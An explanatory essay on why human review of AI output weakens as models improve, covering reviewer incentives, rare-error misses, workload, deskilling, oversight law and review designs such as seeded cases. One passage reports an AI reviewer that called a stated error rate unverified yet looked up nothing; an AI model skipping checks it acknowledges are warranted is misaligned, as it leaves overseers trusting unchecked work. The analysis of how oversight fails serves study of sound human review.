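On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Three withdrawals in one day are a poor guide to how many other errors remain, because people had barely started reading the manuscripts.

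The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code. If each of the roughly 400 without code took a specialist a week to check, one person would need nearly eight years to check them all. For the 325 or so with code, a computer can check the reasoning, and a person has to confirm only that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. Someone must still decide whether the result is interesting, which no proof checker can do.

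Some judgments have no firm standard. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and compared the models' choices on 92 pairs with experts' labels. They estimated that a person would match the labels 77% of the time. If two people each matched them that often, and their disagreements with the labels were unrelated, they would agree with each other only about 65% of the time. A reviewer who disagrees with a label may have made a mistake, or may have noticed something the experts missed.

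The best model matched the labels in about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and a score this high is more likely to be luck when it is the best of several models' scores. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

A seeded case is of limited use for judgments like these, because a careful reviewer will often miss the "right" answer. A manager can still test for ratification without knowing which proposal is better, by telling half of the reviewers that a model recommended the first proposal and the other half that it recommended the second. If most reviewers in both groups choose the proposal they were told the model recommended, they are following the recommendation.

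## Why does review weaken as models improve?

The better a model is, the less often its reviewer finds anything wrong. A caseworker who decides 50 cases a day sees about five errors a day if the model is wrong 10% of the time, but only about one every four weeks if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. At the lower error rate, the caseworker gains less from each check and gets less practice at recognising errors. Good, cheap models also produce more output, which leaves less time to review each item.

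### Paying people to check

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses what it would cost to keep a reviewer checking. It assumes that an AI's output is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e*, and *c*(*e*) measures the time and trouble this takes. If the output is wrong, the reviewer finds and corrects the error with probability *q*(*e*). The reviewer never changes a right answer to a wrong one, and the employer can't see the reviewer's effort.

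Suppose the employer pays a bonus for each final output that is correct. A reviewer who approves everything already earns the bonus whenever the AI is right. Effort changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong and the reviewer notices, so it raises the chance of a bonus by *p* × *q*(*e*). Checking is worth the reviewer's trouble only if:

- bonus ≥ *c*(*e*) / (*p* × *q*(*e*))

If a check costs the reviewer $2 and always catches any error, the bonus must be at least $20 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $200 at 1% and $2,000 at 0.1%. The employer would pay that bonus on every correct output, so at 0.1% each $2 check would cost the employer $2,000. Verifying only a tenth of the outputs doesn't help, because the reviewer would be a tenth as likely to earn the bonus, so it would have to be ten times as large.

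Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they concluded that an organisation might reasonably prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. For example, if an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 95% of its errors, 0.5% of outputs remain wrong. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and nobody checks it, twice as many remain wrong.

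Yin and colleagues extend the result to every payment rule based only on accuracy, including rules that compare reviewers with one another. They prove that, for a reviewer who cares only about average pay, the payment must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p* as the error rate *p* falls. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, this minimum triples, while the simple bonus grows a hundredfold.

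However, their proof requires the same rule to keep reviewers working at every error rate. An employer who knows the rate can do better by paying by the batch. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time and the reviewer checks nothing, there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 outputs in a batch are right. A bonus of about $3,200 for a perfect batch, or $3.20 per output, is enough to justify $2,000 worth of checking. The scheme is harsh, because a reviewer who misses one error loses the whole bonus, and somebody must still find out whether all 1,000 outputs were right.

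Yin and colleagues propose making the AI's output wrong on purpose in a small share of cases and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting those errors. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, a $40 bonus justifies a check that costs the reviewer $2 of effort. The employer pays an average of $2 per output in bonuses, however accurate the AI is. Ordinary spot checks don't maintain this incentive as the AI improves, because they contain only the errors it makes naturally.

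The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted errors without checking. If they think an ordinary-looking case has only a 2.5% chance of containing one, the bonus must double to $80. If they can always tell, they have no reason to check the other cases. The employer must also know the right answer to each planted case and roughly how reviewers respond to money. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme with simulated reviewers, so their experiments don't show how people would behave.

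The theory doesn't allow negative payments, so it leaves out fines, lawsuits and dismissal. It also leaves out professional pride and concern for the people affected, which may help explain why Allegheny County's call screeners resisted faulty scores even though they got no bonus for each correction.

### Errors that rarely appear

A reviewer who is trying hard can still miss errors because they are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and usually study it in visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

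The total number of misses still fell. Among 1,000 images, missing 7% of 500 targets means 35 misses, while missing 30% of 10 targets means 3. A better model can therefore lead reviewers to miss a larger share of its errors and still leave fewer errors overall.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to study what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting a target. They missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms.

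Some of this caution is sensible, since a weak suspicion is usually a false alarm when errors are rare. But missing a weapon is far worse than searching a bag needlessly, and a screener who mainly wants to be right most of the time will set the threshold for searching a bag too high.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect. It was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which few reviewers do at work. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, possibly because journals are less likely to publish small studies that find no effect. But professionals were not significantly less prone to the effect than novices.

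Boredom may be as important as caution. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect, because statistical models that included one fitted almost as well.

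If wandering attention is the main cause, reviewers should get worse the longer they work. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson et al., 2024) found no such decline among 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Researchers have expected this decline since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes.

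The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 women, even though fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer found at screening. They became faster, and the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They set their own pace and chose when to take breaks, which a reviewer with a quota may not be able to do. They were also looking for cancer themselves, with no AI answer to approve.

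Finding an error can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, gave participants some tasks in which the agent failed visibly and others in which it made an error with no visible sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, users of a better agent will see fewer of the failures that prompt them to look closely.

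### More output than reviewers can read

Even well-paid, alert reviewers have limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time needed to review each one properly, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. If a department receives 1,000 outputs a week and each takes six minutes to review, it needs 100 hours of reviewers' time. If the number of outputs triples and the hours stay the same, each output gets two minutes.

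A more accurate model may not make up for reviewers having less time per output. Suppose a department receives 1,000 outputs a week, the model is wrong in 2% of them, and reviewers with six minutes per output catch 60% of the errors. Of the 20 errors a week, 8 get through. A new model is wrong half as often, but the department now receives 3,000 outputs a week, so there are 30 errors. If reviewers with two minutes per output catch only 30% of them, 21 get through.

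Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, provides some evidence that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Examiners who had less time for each application after a promotion searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Some institutions have already seen a surge in submissions. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting, though one month may not be a trend. In 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month.

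If the work grows by a constant percentage each year and reviewers' hours grow by a constant amount, the work will eventually exceed the hours. A department that has twice the hours it needs and can't add more will run out in 2.6 years if the work grows by 30% a year, and in about 5 years if it grows by 15%. Doubling the staff at the start would delay the shortage by another 2.6 years at the faster rate. Slowing the growth of submissions can therefore delay the shortage as much as a large increase in staff.

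Naito's argument is theoretical, and he did not measure any institution's capacity. There is no shortage if reviewers' hours grow as fast as the work, or if better tools keep reducing the time a proper review takes. The argument applies best where anyone can submit work. A hospital that uses AI to read scans has only as many scans as its patients need, so a better model doesn't automatically give its radiologists more to review.

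### Losing the skill to do the work unaided

People who rely on a model may also become worse at the task, which would make the model's errors harder for them to recognise. The best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can highlight possible growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which examined only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The study didn't randomly assign anyone to use the software, so different patients or seasonal changes could account for some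 of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

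| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after losing the software as before getting it. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

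The two studies are hard to reconcile fully. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31% after adjustment. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the uncertainty range runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. But the studies counted different growths, and most of the Norwegian doctors used the software for only about 100 examinations. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Neither study shows what happens to doctors after years of using AI, or to those who trained with it from the start.

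### When checking less is sensible

Checking a good model less can be a reasonable decision. If a check costs $2 and catches any error present, it is worth making only when the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error is more than $2. At an error rate of 0.1%, an error must cost more than $2,000 to justify the check, and a reviewer would need a bonus of about that much per error caught to make checking worthwhile. If errors cost less than that, the organisation loses nothing overall when its reviewers stop checking.

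In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer makes this calculation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each containing nine figures from company accounts, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The model could look up the correct figures, but Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it let through as 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

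When the instructions gave the true error rate, the AI reviewer checked more as the rate rose. At 2%, it looked up nothing in about three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it checked every figure in every review.

When the instructions gave an error rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, the AI reviewer usually checked nothing. It let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI reviewer described the rate as unverified and then looked up nothing.

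The experiment is not direct evidence about people, who rarely have exact costs in front of them. It also tested only one AI model on one kind of task. But for any reviewer, checking less is sensible only if the model is as reliable as the reviewer thinks.

Lijo also works out how long a reviewer should spend on each draft. In his example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. The reviewer should then spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and about 4 minutes if 2% do. Either way, errors remain in about 0.85% of drafts, so the better model saves time without making the finished work more accurate. Once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, checking takes more time than it saves on average. These figures assume that each draft contains at most one error, and that the chance of finding it in the next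 minute stays the same throughout the review.

To be 95% confident that a model is this reliable, with errors in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. The drafts must be of the same kind as the ones the organisation wants to stop reviewing, and a new version of the model might need a new set. Trusting the model too much also wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, when errors are common enough, a reviewer who thinks they are ten times rarer than they are loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, including time lost to missed errors, compared with 7 minutes for a reviewer who thinks they are ten times more common.

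Checking remains worthwhile at very low error rates if an error is costly enough. The table gives the average loss per output if nobody checks, for two sizes of error:

| Error rate | Errors cost $500 each | Errors cost $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | $50 | $5,000 |
| **1%** | $5 | $500 |
| **0.1%** | $0.50 | $50 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a $2 check is worth making if an error costs $50,000, but not if it costs $500. A reviewer who earns a $5 bonus for each correct output has no financial reason to make the check either way. The difference between the check's value to the organisation and its value to the reviewer is greatest when errors are rare and very harmful, as they can be in medicine or child protection.

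Checking can also save more than it costs when errors are rare and inexpensive, if they share a cause. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a month, an average of 10 are wrong, and each error costs $500. If the errors are unrelated, checking 300 outputs costs $600 but saves only $150, because it prevents 0.3 errors on average.

Now suppose the model makes no errors in most months, but in one month out of ten a faulty update makes 100 outputs wrong. The average is still 10 errors a month. In a bad month, a random check of 300 outputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the organisation then traces the fault before acting on the outputs, it can correct all 100. The same $600 of checking then saves about $4,750 a month on average. Even if the organisation had to check all the remaining outputs after finding the first error, the savings would still exceed the cost of checking.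 A reviewer who had stopped checking after several months without an error would miss the fault.

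## When does the law count human review as real?

Some laws require a person to take part in a decision, so an organisation may have to keep its reviewers even when checking costs more than it saves. These laws protect nobody if any approval satisfies them, so legislators and courts have tried to define what the reviewer must do. A few courts and regulators have also asked for evidence that the reviewer did it.

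### Article 22 and the token human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises, or the person has explicitly consented to. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

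The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. If a bank refuses a loan automatically, the article applies. If an employee must click "confirm" on every refusal, and always does, the applicant gets the same refusal for the same reasons, but the bank can argue that a person took part. If that argument succeeded, any organisation could avoid the rule by adding a confirmation step.

European data protection authorities have tried to close this loophole in their guidelines. Human involvement can't be merely symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on Dutch case law.

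### When a score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, looked at how much influence the computer had, not at what the reviewer did. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which facts it had used or how it weighted them. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

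A German court had found that a low credit score from SCHUFA led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice concluded that the score played a "determining role", so calculating it was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Otherwise OQ, the rejected applicant, would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

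Article 22 may therefore still apply to the score even if a bank employee signs off on the decision. In its complaint about the UK Home Office, Privacy International similarly treats the automatic "harm score" for people wearing GPS tags as a solely automated decision.

The ruling helps people who want to know why they were refused, but it is a poor test of whether the bank's employee exercised judgment. Careful and careless employees can both follow the score "in almost all cases". A bank could also appear to rely less on the score by approving some low scorers at random, but this would lead to more bad loans without its employees exercising any more judgment.

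### The Uber drivers

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on Uber's deactivation of four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged suspicious activity, which employees in Kraków then investigated. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court accepted that the human involvement was meaningful because Uber explained that two members of a specialist team had to agree before it deactivated an account.

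The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, the court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. In the shorter translation quoted by the trade publication TaxiPoint, the involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Eurofound, an EU agency, goes a little further, recording a finding that the reviews were only symbolic. But the court did not establish that the employees approved everything without looking.

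*Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, and the court noted that their qualifications were also unclear. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

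An interview is better evidence of real review than a written procedure, since it leaves a record and may give the reviewer information the software didn't have. But an employee who has already decided can also hold an interview. The court had no figures on how often drivers kept their accounts after an interview, which would have been more convincing. If 30 of 100 interviewed drivers had kept their accounts, the interviews could plausibly have changed some decisions. If none had, either the software was very accurate or the interviews were a formality.

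The two courts reached different conclusions about the same procedure largely because the appeal court wanted more proof. A rule that two employees must agree shows what Uber told them to do, but not whether they exercised judgment, since they would also always agree if both only ratified the prediction.

The appeal ruling also gave companies a reason to add a reviewer. Metikoš points out that the court limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so a driver can lose that right because an employee took part, even if the algorithm had most of the influence. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020, and Metikoš prefers that interpretation. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has since added a separate right to an explanation when a person makes a significant decision using the output of certain high-risk systems.

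Regulators find it easier to punish a company that has no reviewer. In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations, which were for suspected fraud and low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026). Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal and denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Because the regulator found no human involvement, the fine doesn't show how much would have been enough.

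The Dutch Data Protection Authority addressed this question in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), guidance that draws on court decisions, research and its own staff's experience. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the draft required reviewers to have the authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. The second requirement is much harder to meet, because a company can grant authority in one sentence of a job description, but to show that reviewers use it properly, someone has to find out which outputs were wrong.

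Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform that, according to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026), would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change. Nearly a year after the proposal, the law firm NautaDutilh wrote in *The Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had not yet taken a position and that the existing rules remained fully in force.

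### An article that names automation bias

The AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the reviewer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
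- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Organisations that use these systems must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Most of this list describes what a reviewer should be able to do. Article 14 sets no limit on the share of errors that reviewers may miss. Reviewers could pass a company's training course on automation bias and keep approving wrong outputs. Awareness may not be enough, since the Greek teachers who distrusted AI still left much of its harsh marking in place.

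The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, border control and asylum. If each person misses half of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the false matches will get through, compared with half if the second person trusts the first.

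None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. But the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new date. NautaDutilh gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

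### Britain and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't list what a reviewer must know or do, but ministers can define meaningful involvement in regulations. The Act also loosened the rules on automated decisions, so organisations can make most of them if they inform people and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

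The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted more specific rules in 2025 for businesses that use technology to replace human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Businesses already doing so have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business falls outside the rules if its reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

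An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. That draft would have been close to the SCHUFA ruling. The final rules don't apply to a decision if its reviewer meets the three conditions, no matter how often that reviewer agrees with the computer.

The table compares what the reviewer needs under each set of rules:

| | GDPR guidelines | EU AI Act | UK Act | California |
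|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Competence to change the decision | Understanding of the system's limits and output; training | Not specified | Ability to interpret and use the output |
| **Information** | All relevant data | Instructions for the system | Not specified | The output and anything else relevant |
| **Authority** | Power to change the decision | Power to override the output | Not specified | Power to change the decision |
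| **Time** | No minimum | "Support", but no minimum time | Not specified | No minimum |

The last row matters because too little time can make a review ineffective even when the other three requirements are met. The court lawyers in Los Angeles met those three but had only about four minutes for each case. A fixed minimum time would be crude because some cases are much easier than others, but a law could require an organisation to justify the time it allows.

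### Do oversight laws make matters worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibited solely automated decisions, some emphasised that officials kept their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. Green argued that all three approaches rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which, according to the evidence, they can't do reliably. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate tool by pointing to the official who checks it, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

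Green's view of reviewers is too pessimistic to hold in general. Allegheny County's call screeners resisted faulty scores, and German radiologists found cancers in images that software had labelled normal. But his argument depends only on a weaker claim, that a law shouldn't assume reviewers will catch errors when nobody has tested whether they do.

Whether a weak review requirement does harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose officials working alone make mistakes in 10% of cases, a tool alone makes them in 30%, and officials reviewing the tool make them in 15%. Requiring review halves the errors, from 30% to 15%, if the agency was going to automate the decision anyway, but raises them by half, from 10% to 15%, if the agency adopted the tool only because officials would review it. Michigan's fraud accusations probably fit the first case, because review seems to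 have removed many errors from a system the agency was already using.

One reply to Green is that a law can require evidence that review works, and he proposes something similar himself. Under his scheme, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm and support its plan for human oversight with research. The public could then examine and reject the proposal. The evidence would need updating because the way people use a tool can change, as it did among Kentucky's judges.

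European law already has a basis for such a demand. In the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice repeated that an organisation must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's principles. The Amsterdam appeal court similarly expected Uber to support its account of the review with evidence.

### What records can prove

An organisation can meet many of these requirements on paper by describing a procedure. Its records provide a better test:

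| Requirement | Describes a procedure | Can be tested from records |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | A training certificate | Results on cases with known answers |
| **Information** | A list of available documents | Which documents the reviewer opened, and when |
| **Authority** | A rule that permits overrides | How many overrides managers reversed |
| **Time** | A staffing plan | Minutes spent on each case |

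Some of these records can only rule out proper review. If a reviewer approved a 50-page file after three seconds, they can't have read it in that time, but having the file open for ten minutes doesn't prove that they studied it. No record can directly show that a reviewer analysed the output, as California requires, or remained aware of automation bias.

Override records can show what share of errors reviewers correct, if someone also checks a sample of approved cases. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 outputs and override 100, and 80 of those 100 outputs were wrong. An inspector then examines a random sample of 400 of the 9,900 approved outputs and finds that 8 were wrong. That suggests about 198 errors among the approvals, so the reviewers corrected roughly 80 of 278 errors, or 29%. The GDPR, the AI Act, the UK Act and the Californian rules all leave open whether 29% would be enough.

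## Which design features make review independent?

Laws on human oversight leave most of the design to the organisation, which has to arrange the work so that the reviewer notices the model's errors. This is harder than giving somebody the authority to correct them. People who consulted oracles had a similar problem because they couldn't see how an oracle reached its answers, and some devised tests.

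### How people tested their oracles

Mambila diviners test the spider in every session, according to Zeitlyn. They ask the same question twice in the same pot, but swap the stick and the stone the second time. If the animal pushes the cards to the left both times, the two answers contradict each other and the diviners can reject them.

Diviners also ask questions with known answers. About once a month, a diviner puts a special porridge into the burrows and tells the animals to tell the truth or die. Two or three days later he asks "Am I here?" or "Will I eat maize porridge today?" He abandons a pot that keeps answering such questions wrongly or disagreeing with the other pots. Diviners often put a question to several pots and say they believe an answer only if the pots agree. Zeitlyn never saw this rule decide a case, because diviners usually read conflicting results as extra detail.

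The second fowl in the Zande poison oracle, for which the operator reversed the question, was a similar safeguard.

The most famous test of an oracle is in Herodotus's *Histories*, from the fifth century BC. Croesus, the king of Lydia, sent messengers to seven oracles with orders to ask, on the hundredth day after they left, what he was doing at that moment. He spent the day boiling a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze pot. The oracle at Delphi described the dish, and Croesus trusted it from then on. When he asked whether to attack Persia, the oracle told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and was defeated, which destroyed his own empire.

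In the story, which may be a legend, Croesus tested the oracle on a present fact with one clear answer, then relied on it for an ambiguous prediction. This was a mistake because a test is good evidence only about questions like those in the test.

The Mambila tests have a different weakness. A diviner who abandons a failing pot blames that pot and keeps trusting divination. Suppose he asks each of eight pots three yes-or-no questions with known answers, and the pots give random answers. On average, one pot will get all three right. He keeps that pot, although its next answer is as likely to be wrong as right. To find out whether spider divination works, he would have to count the right and wrong answers from every pot, including the ones he abandoned. An organisation makes the same mistake if it replaces reviewers who fail a test but never measures what share of errors its review step catches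 overall.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

In *judgment before verdict*, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the model's. Researchers call steps like this *cognitive forcing functions*, because they interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos published the best-known experiment on them in 2021. As *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises it, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, but they preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require this. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

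Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations. The steps failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the reviewers who most need help.

Recording a decision also doesn't stop people from changing it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, people's final estimates were on average about halfway between their own unaided estimate and the AI's. Someone who estimated 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would typically settle on about 30%. Averaging two equally good estimates often improves on both, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But a wrong prediction can still influence someone who has already made a judgment.

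Having reviewers record a decision before they see the model's answer shows what they would have decided alone, even if it doesn't improve the final decisions. Suppose reviewers' first decisions differ from the model's in 100 of 1,000 cases, and they switch to the model's answer in 80 of those. An audit finds that 50 of the switches corrected the reviewer's mistake and 30 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If the organisation had recorded only the final decisions, it would see a 98% agreement rate but not the 30 model errors that reviewers had first caught and then accepted.

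*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software that builds this procedure into the evaluation of documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before the software shows them the AI's alongside it, with the supporting passages. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the software on one research paper but didn't measure whether it improves decisions.

The main drawback of requiring a full judgment from the reviewer is the time it takes. If a full judgment takes ten minutes and checking the model's answer takes two, requiring a full judgment in every case makes review take five times as long. Requiring it in a random tenth of cases raises the average only from two minutes to nearly three. The sample would show how reviewers decide on their own, but it wouldn't make them any more independent in the other cases.

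### Planting cases with known answers

A *seeded case* is a test case with a known answer, mixed in with a reviewer's real work. Airports use them routinely. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells a screener who spots it that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that screeners would otherwise get little feedback, because real threats are rare.

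Seeded cases can also help people find real targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real displays contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T. False alarms remained rare.

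In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but didn't inspect more shapes in total. A later experiment suggested that planting works because it makes targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

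Planting easy errors may do little to help reviewers find hard ones. In Beck's experiment, people caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that required knowing the reporting rules. A department that planted only swapped digits would get a reassuring result and might leave its reviewers no better at applying the rules.

Results should also distinguish between types of error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital drill with planted hazards, the typical participant handled six of eight items correctly. But only 55% noticed the patient's documented allergy to the drug, which the overall score would not show.

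It takes a fair number of seeded cases to judge one reviewer. Suppose a department plants 40 wrong outputs and a reviewer approves all of them. If the reviewer's true catch rate is *c*, the chance of missing all 40 is:

- (1 − *c*)⁴⁰

This chance is 5% when *c* is about 7%, so the department can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches less than about 7% of errors like these. If the reviewer had missed ten out of ten, the limit would be 26%. A reviewer who caught 20 of the 40 would have a true catch rate between about 34% and 66%.

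If a reviewer handles 50 cases a day and one in 50 is a seeded case, collecting 40 results takes 40 working days. The department could get 40 results in four days by pooling those of ten reviewers, but these would measure the group's overall performance and could hide one reviewer who approves everything.

A reviewer who rejects every output will catch every planted error. The department should therefore also plant outputs that it knows are right and count how many the reviewer rejects. It must remove each planted error before it takes effect, so that nobody loses a benefit because of a test.

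Planted errors may still differ from the ones the model makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about AI in software security, proposes measuring this with a ratio: the share of the model's own errors that a reviewer misses, divided by the share of independently planted errors the reviewer misses. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, while a higher ratio means the reviewer tends to overlook the same things as the model.

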